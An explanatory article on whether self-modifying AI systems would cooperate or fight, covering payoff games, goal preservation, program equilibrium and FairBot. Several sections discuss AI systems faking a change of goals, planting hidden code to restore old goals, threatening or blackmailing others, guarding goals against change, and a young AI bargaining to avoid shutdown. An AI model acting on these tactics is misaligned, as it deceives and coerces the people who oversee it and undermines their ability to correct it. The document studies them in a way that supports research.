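# Would Self-Modifying AI Systems Cooperate or Destroy One Another?

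## What is being asked, and which games frame it?

A self-modifying AI system changes its own goals, strategy or code, or builds the system that will replace it. Researchers in game theory and AI safety ask what would happen if several such systems, with different owners or different ends, had to share a world whose resources each could use alone. They might reach lasting cooperation, or they might fight, which could ruin all of them if they were capable enough. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) lists three abilities through which machine intelligence may change dealings between powerful actors: making credible commitments (promises or threats that others have good reason to believe), modifying themselves or creating successors, and modeling one another. Self-modification affects the other two, because a system that can rewrite itself can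 commit itself to a course of action and can make itself easier or harder for others to model.

People arguing online about advanced AI have defended two simple, extreme answers. The optimistic answer is that capable systems will always reach a settlement, because two systems that agree on how a war would end can divide the stakes accordingly and save the resources the war would have used up. The pessimistic answer is that they will always end up attacking one another, because a system clever enough to prove its peaceful intentions is clever enough to forge the proof, and the safe response to an untrustworthy rival is to get rid of it. Optimists and pessimists make opposite assumptions about whether each side can believe the other's promises. Whether a promise is believable depends on what the systems can change about themselves and what each would gain by breaking its word, and both vary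 from case to case.

### What a system can change about itself

"Self-modification" covers changes to a system's goals, strategy, code, or successor. Its goals are the outcomes it is trying to bring about, which theorists usually write as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Its strategy is its plan for pursuing those goals, including any binding promises or threats. Its code is the program that carries out the plan, and its successor is a separate system that takes over its work. In practice these changes overlap, since an edit to the code may alter the strategy and a successor may have new goals. But a rival has reason to distinguish them, because a system that adopts a peaceful strategy while keeping its old goals still has whatever motive it had for attacking and can switch back.

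The evidence for self-modification is strongest for code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent, a Python program wrapped around a language model, with one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. In each round, a selection routine picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a missing feature, and writes it into its own codebase. The new version takes the benchmark and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in software repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

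The machine could not change its language model, the routine that picks parents, or the benchmark that decides what counts as better. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later let an agent also rewrite the procedure by which it proposes changes, again with a frozen model and a fixed test. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a related loop for eight days. Of 99 proposed rewrites of a research agent, seven passed, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. However, a second agent did the editing, and that agent was designed by people and did not change during the run. Whether this is self-modification depends on whether the two agents count as one system. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that any claim of self-modification has to say where it draws the system's boundary.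 Koch also separates the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that revise those rules, and the criterion that judges the revisions, and finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system revising its own criterion. All three code-rewriting systems above work toward a score that their designers chose.

The nearest case of a change in goals or strategy outside a benchmark is an edit to an agent's text files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) spent two weeks probing six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, messaging and tools. OpenClaw keeps each agent's persona and operating instructions in files that it feeds to the model on every turn, and the agent can edit those files. Such edits change the agent's stated aims and way of working, but not any leanings the underlying model has from training. The six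 agents seldom acted on their own initiative and mostly asked people for detailed instructions. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), an agent's subagents, its owner, and attackers who steer it with planted text can also edit the files.

Edits of this sort are also easy to reverse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improving agents into those that update the model's parameters and those that update the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools, control logic). It describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to undo. This is convenient for engineers, but it makes trust between systems harder. If a system can quickly restore its old instructions, a rival can infer little from the new ones about how it will behave later.

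People and AI systems still work together to build the next AI systems. Anthropic has not reached the point where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In November 2026 the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for most of the increase, while human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AI systems have nonetheless taken over parts of the work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 devised training that moved an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 much closer to the final model on ten behaviour problems, though people chose the problems and judged the results, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*. In *Athanor*,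 by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), four Claude agents took 104 hours to train a small raw language model, rather than a successor to themselves, to the level of the version its vendor had released.

Game theorists mostly study a more idealised agent that knows its own goals, chooses the action that best serves them and, in the strongest versions, can rewrite any part of itself.

### Three games that differ by one number

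Suppose two such systems, A and B, share a data centre. Each can keep to its half (cooperate) or try to seize the other's (defect). In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair and higher numbers better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

To predict the outcome, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B because the payoffs are symmetric. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though each system would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

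The game becomes a stag hunt if only the payoff for seizing the other's half changes, from 5 to 2. That payoff might be lower because the two halves do far more when they run together. The name refers to hunters who can bring down a stag only as a pair but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

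A does best here by matching B's choice, since it gets 3 rather than 2 if B cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B cooperates with probability p, A gets an average of 3p by cooperating and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, by defecting, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half. At exactly one half A is indifferent, which gives a third, unstable equilibrium in which both choose by a coin toss. Two systems with nothing to gain from betraying each other can still both defect and get 1 each, simply because each suspects that the other expects it to defect.

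The third game, chicken, is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoff for mutual defection lowered from 1 to −10, because a clash now wrecks the data centre. It is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

A does best to defect if B cooperates, which earns A 5, and to cooperate if B defects, which earns A 0. That makes two equilibria, in each of which one player defects and the other cooperates. In a third, both defect at random. If B defects with probability q, A expects 3(1 − q) from cooperating and 5(1 − q) − 10q from defecting, and the two are equal at q = 1/6. When both play this way, they both defect and crash once in every 36 meetings on average, even though neither has made a mistake.

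### Why the answer depends on the game

Clifton, following Macy and Flache, separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma above has both, with greed at 2 and fear at 1. The stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only greed.

Reassurance can bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, because a system that is confident its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. It doesn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a system would defect even against a partner it trusted completely, and more intelligence would only bring it to that conclusion sooner. Repeated play allows cooperative equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma too. In chicken, a system that is confident the other side is peaceable has a reason to press on. So the optimist's prediction looks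 reasonable for systems in a stag hunt that can talk to each other, and the pessimist's for strangers in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Nobody knows which payoff table future AI systems will face. The payoffs would change with technology. A weapon that cripples a rival before it can respond raises the reward for defecting against a cooperator, and weapons that leave both sides in ruins lower the payoff when both defect. Clifton also cautions that many real conflicts do not fit in a two-by-two table, since the parties hide information and bargain over long periods. He adds that AI systems may run on a messy mix of learned heuristics that no utility function captures well.

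### Norms and destruction

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare, and counts norms among the informal, decentralised institutions that support it. Here, a cooperative norm is a shared pattern of cooperation that each system has reason to keep while the others keep it. Mutual cooperation in the stag hunt meets this definition on the table's payoffs alone. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, it fails to do so because either system would gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, so something outside the table has to give each system a reason to cooperate.

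Mutual destruction is conflict that leaves every system far worse off than an available settlement would have, and at worst destroys them all. It is an extreme form of what Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls costly conflict, in which all the parties prefer some other available outcome to the one they get. Two systems that get 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma are in costly conflict, but they survive. The outcome in chicken where each system gets −10 is mutual destruction. A war that one side wins and prefers to any possible deal is neither costly conflict nor mutual destruction, however badly the loser fares.

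Both terms concern the systems' own interests, which may differ from people's. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Their third category is collusion, in which agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as in a market. A stable norm among AI systems could be a form of collusion.

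### How self-modification changes the game

A self-modifying system may be able to change the payoff table, which an ordinary player has to accept as given. The most drastic way is to build a successor. In a value merger, also called a value handshake, two systems build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If it takes over everything both of them controlled, only one player is left and there is no dilemma. Access to code instead adds moves to the table. Clifton imagines systems that let their counterparts inspect copies of them until the counterparts are satisfied about what commitments are in place. A system that can check in this way can choose to cooperate only if the other's program will do the same, an option missing from all three tables.

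Changes of strategy can help or harm the systems that make them. In chicken, suppose one system visibly deletes its own ability to back down. Its rival can then yield and get 0, or refuse and get −10. If the rival yields, the first system gets 5. If both systems delete the ability at the same moment, they crash and each gets −10.

A system that changes its goals changes its payoffs. Suppose that A, in the prisoner's dilemma, alters itself so that seizing B's half is worth only 2 to it. A's payoffs are now those of the stag hunt, while B's are still those of the prisoner's dilemma. B gains by defecting whatever A does, and A's best reply is still to defect, so they still get 1 each. If B makes the same change, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. A will then cooperate only if it thinks B is more likely than not to cooperate, so it needs some reason to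 believe that B's goals have really changed.

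## Why would an AI system change its own goals to be trusted?

An agent with a goal has a reason to keep it, because it can only judge a new goal by its current one. A system that wants paperclips would switch to wanting thumbtacks only if the switch led to more paperclips, which it almost never would. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known version of this argument. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, perhaps from a malicious suggestion, and then works against everything it used to care about. An agent that foresees this will guard its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this motive goal-content integrity and considered it in a sense more basic than survival, since software that can copy itself need not care which copy survives as long as one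 still pursues the goal.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into a theorem. In its model, an agent chooses two things at every step: an action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be any utility function. Its choices depend on how it values the future. One kind of agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have by then. If this agent were set to play chess through a text interface and a bug let it fix its own utility at the maximum, it would exploit the bug and lose interest in chess. A second kind scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how new goals would change its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal plan for this second kind of agent leaves its goals essentially unchanged.

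Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent which drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time the old goal goes unmet the agent no longer holds it. One critic, replying online, gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, since she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one. The critic seems right about any agent that scores the future by its present goals, which is the kind Everitt and colleagues describe. The rest of this section focuses on such agents because they are the harder case. If the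 philosophers are right about other agents, those agents need less reason to change their goals.

### When others respond to the goals themselves

Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a system has to physically store its utility function. A utility function might refer to itself, or might take up so much storage that the system gains by deleting parts it will never use. Omohundro credited the third exception to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may add to its utility function a preference for retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so sets back its other goals, and then show the new function to its opponent. An opponent that believes the change is real has less reason to attack. Bostrom described a peaceful counterpart, in which a system that is missing out on deals because nobody trusts it could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal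 and let others verify the change.

Economists had already asked this question about people. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observed that a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that being known to blush is a great advantage in dealings that require trust. Although people cannot choose whether to blush, a system that can rewrite itself could choose to have an equivalent trait.

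The theorem about goal preservation does not rule out an AI system changing its own goals to be trusted. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the environment sends back to the agent cannot depend on the agent's self-modifications. They call this assumption mainly technical, and it is reasonable if nothing outside the agent can observe its internals. If a rival can inspect those internals and react to what it finds, the assumption fails and the proof no longer applies.

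Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, built a general argument on the third exception. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and theirs is an idealised agent with an explicit utility function, unlike any system now in use. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which such an agent would want to change its goals:

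1. It expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

An AI system that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would fail the second condition and would probably leave its goals alone.

A model of people rather than machines shows why the third condition is needed. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which some players are selfish and others get a bonus from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier for that game and a bonus of 3, players who get the bonus cooperate only if they think their partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If fewer than half the players are of this kind and nobody can tell who they are, everyone defects, including those who would get the bonus.

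The first condition can look contradictory. If the behaviour that the new goals would produce serves the old goals better, the system could apparently just behave that way and keep the old goals. This might not work, because other agents may respond to the goals themselves as well as to the behaviour, and breaking the deal may at some point serve the old goals better.

### A promise to Alice

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step game in which Alice first chooses to play Nice or Mean. The AI system prefers Nice and promises to reward her for it, but decides whether to give the reward only after she has played. They give no numbers, but the following ones fit their description.

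| What happens | Alice gets | The system gets, by its original goals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice, no reward | −2 | 10 |
| Alice plays Nice, reward paid | 4 | 6 |

Alice and the system both prefer the last row to the first. But once Alice has played Nice, the system gets 10 by keeping the reward and 6 by paying it, so it keeps it. Alice can work this out in advance, so she plays Mean, and both get 0.

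Suppose the system now edits its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, and Alice can see the edit. After she plays Nice, keeping the reward is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the system and paying it is worth 6. Alice therefore expects the system to pay, so she plays Nice, and it pays. Under its original utility function, the system gets 6 instead of 0, which satisfies the first condition. Any penalty above 4 would have the same effect.

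A rule in the system's code that forced it to pay would reassure Alice just as well, as long as the rule held. The advantage of changing its goals is that the system then has no reason to look for a way out of paying.

Miller and colleagues accept that reputation can sometimes make the edit unnecessary, since a system that expects to deal with Alice many times has reason to pay her anyway. But the gain from a single betrayal may be too large, and self-modification itself makes reputation less effective. A system that has cheated can make itself value honesty the next day and start again, so it loses less by cheating, and others should rely less on its fear of a bad reputation. Also, once everyone knows that the edit is available, a system that declines to make it looks dishonest. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that compels the speaker to tell the truth. If it were available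 before a first date or a criminal trial, people would distrust anyone who refused to cast it.

### The same edit makes threats

In another version of the game, the system threatens Alice instead of promising her anything. If she plays Mean, it can punish her, which lowers her payoff by 3 and its own by 1. Alice knows that it would never do this under its original goals. The system therefore edits itself to value punishing her at 2, which makes punishment worth 2 − 1 = 1 to it. Alice now expects −3 from Mean and −2 from Nice, so she plays Nice, and the system gives her nothing in return.

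The system now gets 10 by its original goals, compared with 6 from the promise. In general, a system has to give something up to keep a promise that works, but it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. None of the three conditions favours promises over threats, and in this game a system that cared only about its original goals would choose to threaten.

If Alice is also a self-modifying system, she can respond by changing her own goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could give itself an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail, and make the change public. A blackmailer who believed in the penalty would have little reason to threaten the system. Self-modification could also protect a system against Pascal's mugging, a kind of extortion in which someone demands a small payment and threatens a harm so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs the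 payment. The system could stop caring about such remote possibilities when someone uses them as leverage.

Blackmail is hard to define, however. A barista who will not hand over a latte without $3.95 and someone who refuses any less than $80 of a $100 pot both withhold something until they get paid, but only the second is close to a blackmailer. A system that defined blackmail too broadly would refuse ordinary trade or lose the option of buying off some of its enemies, while too narrow a definition would leave it open to any threat worded to fall outside it.

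In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might visibly modify itself to hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to torment it, which would serve its original goal of having more paperclips of any colour.

### Honesty and toughness can backfire

Visible honesty doesn't always benefit an AI system. In another of their games, a system must defend a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure raids the surrounding fields. Suppose the system loses 10 points if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided.

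If everyone knows that the system can lie, its statements carry no information, so the attacker raids every time and the system loses 2. If everyone knows that it cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so silence reveals a weak castle. Economists call this unravelling. The attacker then spares the strong castle and destroys the weak one, for an average loss of 5. With these numbers, the system loses 3 more on average when it cannot lie, but being unable to lie would help it if a raid did more than half as much damage as destruction.

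The system is harmed because it is honest and still free to speak. If it also bound itself to say nothing about its castle, whether strong or weak, the attacker would be unsure and the system would lose only 2. The castle game is therefore a case against crude edits more than against honesty. It suggests that a system would need to foresee its future dealings in some detail before it could choose its new goals well.

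Their bargaining game is more troubling because careful design does not remove the problem. Two agents must agree how to split $100, and they get nothing if they fail. An agent that has modified itself to hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, who prefers $20 to nothing. If two ordinary agents split the money evenly, the choices of goals lead to the following payoffs, in dollars, with A's share first.

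| | B stays ordinary | B insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays ordinary | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A insists on $80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of chicken again, except that the players choose their goals instead of their actions. If neither can see the other's choice before making its own, then in one equilibrium each insists with probability 0.6, so both insist and get nothing in 36% of encounters. A system that could see that the other had already chosen to insist would yield to avoid getting nothing. Each therefore has a reason to commit to its demands quickly, or even before they meet.

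### Faking the change

In the game with Alice, the system gets 6 by changing its goals. If it could persuade her that it had changed them when it had not, she would play Nice, and it would keep the reward and get 10. Miller and colleagues concede that a convincing fake is always better for the system than a real change, because a real change sometimes makes it act against its old goals.

How much damage this does depends on how well Alice can check. Suppose she has a test that a truly changed system always passes and that catches a fake with probability c, and she plays Mean if she catches one. Faking then brings the system 10(1 − c) on average, against 6 for a real change, so faking is the better policy whenever c is below 0.4. Alice can work this out too. If her test is weaker than that, she should expect any system to be faking and play Mean even when it passes, so a system that had really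 changed its goals would get 0. If her test is stronger, real change is the better policy, and she can trust a pass. A fairly weak test is enough here because a successful fake gets only 10 instead of 6. If keeping the reward were worth 100, and paying it still left the system with 6, the test would have to catch 94% of fakes.

The same difficulty is central to the literature on human trust. Frank recognised that selfish people may imitate the signs of a conscience, and Ao and Wu recount that later theorists argued any successful signal will attract mimics until it becomes meaningless. Ao and Wu's own model avoids mimicry by tying the signal to the behaviour. People in the model choose an AI agent to act for them, and one of the available agents cannot defect. A selfish person who chooses that agent to look trustworthy therefore becomes trustworthy for the length of the game.

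But selfish players can see the restriction too, and defect against whoever has accepted it. Ao and Wu find that demand for the restricted agent can disappear as a result. If players may refuse to deal with anyone using an unrestricted agent, demand can survive in some equilibria. A real and visible goal change can therefore still be a mistake if it makes the system cooperate with everybody. To be safe, the system's new willingness to cooperate has to depend on what the other side is like, and programs that read one another's code may be able to meet this condition.

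A system that cannot fake a change of goals might make a real one and plant a mechanism to undo it. Miller and colleagues imagine a virus, hidden near the code, that restores the old utility function after some period. The restoration would have to be involuntary, because by then the system would want to keep its new goals. A system that has changed its goals therefore has reason to search itself for such a device, and to doubt its memory of never having planted one. The resources spent on this search lower the value of changing goals, as does other agents' worry about the same device. Current language-model agents need no such device, since they can restore an old instruction file.

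Miller and colleagues give some reasons to think that others could detect a fake. A system's actions reveal its goals, and a system that acts against its own interests to hide them sets those interests back. A system spread across light-years would have to store its code in many places and coordinate the deception among them. A system that wanted to be trusted could also rewrite its code to make its goals easier to read, and a group of systems could submit their code to a shared program that reported only each system's utility function. These are proposals about what advanced systems might do, and the paper contains no experiments testing them.

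### A chain of agreed changes

Even honest changes to an AI's goals can go wrong when one follows another. Miller and colleagues describe an alliance between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. Suppose that each could make 10 units of its favourite product alone, and that together they can make 12 of each. To bind the alliance, they both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each is better off by its original goal.

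Then a third, more powerful system arrives that wants to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips. It threatens war unless both allies adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 4 units of each product, while surrender would yield 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War is worth 4 under the half-and-half function and surrender is worth 20, so both allies surrender. The former paperclip maximiser has agreed to two changes, each of which looked like an improvement at the time, and it now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Under its original goal, it would have chosen war.

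The proposed safeguard is for the system to give itself a massive penalty, when it adopts its second utility function, for any later change that would leave it worse off according to its first. If it adds such a penalty with every change, it will accept new goals only when they are an improvement according to every set of goals it has had.

The clause protects the paperclip maximiser but can harm its ally. When the third system makes its demand, the protected system refuses, and if the threat was serious, there is a war in which the ally gets 4 thumbtacks instead of 40. An ally that foresaw this might not accept a partner with such a clause. But a third system that could read the clause might never make the threat, knowing it would be refused. Miller and colleagues add that an ally also needs to know that the system cannot easily erase its new fondness for thumbtacks at the next change, so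 any freedom the system keeps to revise its goals makes it harder to trust.

### Would an AI system keep its promises to people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill humanity, deny that AI promises are worth anything. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider a young AI that people could still shut down. It offers to devote a good share of the universe's resources to people later if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse.

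They expect the system to lack anything like human honour, which they regard as a shortcut. Keeping promises is useful when reputation matters, but natural selection could not easily produce genes that made people keep promises only in those cases, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. AI training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. The system would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it. They note that European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

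Omohundro's exception weakens the first of these points. A system with no sense of honour could still give itself one if it benefited from doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares's case rests mostly on their answer to this. They imagine a laboratory and its AI system who both know that a reckless competitor is two months from building something that will destroy them both. Each would gain enormously from an honest deal. But even if the system could bind itself, the people couldn't tell that from a lie, or from an honest mistake by a young system about what it will want when it is more capable. If it offered them tools for checking, they couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

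They compare the people to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if at least 80% of the cars for sale work, and a dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell will offer the broken ones. Alice has the same problem when her test is too weak.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not extend the argument to deals between AI systems. They write that two superintelligences could make binding agreements if they could read each other's minds and verify what they found. The two could also supervise the construction of a third system that both trusted, and hand power over to it in small steps. Their argument implies that promises will be broken between parties of very unequal ability, so a weak AI system facing a much stronger one would be in the same position as humans. Equality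 at the time of the deal may not be enough if one party is going to grow much faster, because the weaker party must then verify what its partner will become, which is harder than verifying what it is now.

### Do intelligence and goals still vary independently?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. It matters to arguments about AI risk because it implies that intelligence alone would not make a machine benevolent. Miller and colleagues present their argument as a challenge to the thesis, because they expect a more intelligent system to understand game theory better and therefore to change its goals in different ways than a less intelligent one would.

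They distinguish two versions of the thesis and claim counterexamples only to the strong one, which says that nearly any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment. The weak version says that each pairing is possible in at least some environment. A highly intelligent system that wants only paperclips could keep that goal if it had no rivals. Among peers who can see its goals and refuse to deal with it, it would have reason to change them. They think that fierce enough competition among the peers might eliminate nearly all of its original goal.

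The counterexamples refute the strong version, but that version is easy to refute. If a powerful agent destroys every paperclip maximiser it finds, none will last in that environment, intelligent or not. Miller and colleagues add a reason to expect milder pressure of this kind wherever systems of similar power can observe one another. Bostrom's own thesis is closer to the weak version. He describes the pairings of intelligence and goals as logically possible, and he had already noted that minds able to modify themselves might not keep the pairing they started with. For example, an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

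The published paper is more carefully worded than the January 2020 preprint, whose title and abstract referred to the orthogonality thesis without qualification. When Häggström (2020) announced publication that December, the title named only the strong thesis and the abstract had a new last sentence: "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI." That follows from the three conditions, because a system has reason to give weight to human welfare while people are strong enough to matter to it and able to see what it wants. In the preprint's opening story, a paperclip maximiser changes its goals while its programmers can still turn it off, and because the change is real, it spares humanity after it has become far more powerful. The programmers could read its goals well enough to make an honest change worthwhile, an ability that Yudkowsky and Soares think people lack.

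## Can systems that read each other's code cooperate?

In the ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player can't make its cooperation depend on the other's move, because neither sees the other's move before choosing. In a program game, each player instead submits a computer program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses that player's move. A Nash equilibrium of a program game is called a program equilibrium.

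The payoffs are still 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other side. But the usual argument for defecting no longer works, because it depends on B's move staying fixed when A switches from cooperating to defecting. In a program game, A can switch only by submitting a different program, and B's program may react to the difference.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is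 a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a program game if each fund lets an AI system with public code allocate its money.

The players in this theory are whoever chooses the programs. They could be human designers, or self-modifying systems choosing the code they will run next. The programs need not compare payoffs.

### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Researchers have rediscovered it several times since the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot.

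If A and B both submit CliqueBot, both cooperate and get 3 each. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects, and A gets 1 at best. The same goes for B, so neither can gain by changing only its own program, and the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

This equilibrium is fragile because the two programs have to match exactly. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, gave two examples of how they might not in a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player might type an extra space. Or one might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs would defect against each other even though these rules mean the same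 thing. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to resemble an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. The two charities might need different code because they support different causes. The problem is worse for systems that modify themselves, since any improvement to a system's code would stop its former partners from recognizing it.

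### Cooperating with whatever provably cooperates

A more flexible program would predict its opponent's move. The obvious method is to run the opponent's code and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

FairBot, another program in the 2014 paper, instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can also be used to prove things about programs, because code can be translated into numbers. If everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent will.

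It is less clear what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with that rule, but so, apparently, would mutual defection. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. With □P standing for "P is provable" and ⊢ for "Peano arithmetic proves", the theorem is:

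If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

A formal system cannot generally prove that the condition holds for every statement, even though we expect provable statements to be true. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system never proves a contradiction, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, and their version of the proof runs as follows.

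1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The proof depends on what the programs do, not on how their code is written, so the two FairBots can be in different programming languages. They can even use somewhat different formal systems. A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds when each program checks only proofs up to some length. The limits must be large enough but need not be equal.

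FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because it looks for a proof of cooperation rather than a proof of defection. The reverse program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, by the same proof with the two moves swapped, even though cooperating by default makes the program sound more generous than FairBot.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed that when a length-limited FairBot meets this reverse program, FairBot defects and gets 5, while the reverse program cooperates and gets 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

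### Refusing to reward unconditional cooperation

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could safely have taken 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second test, and cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, which pass both.

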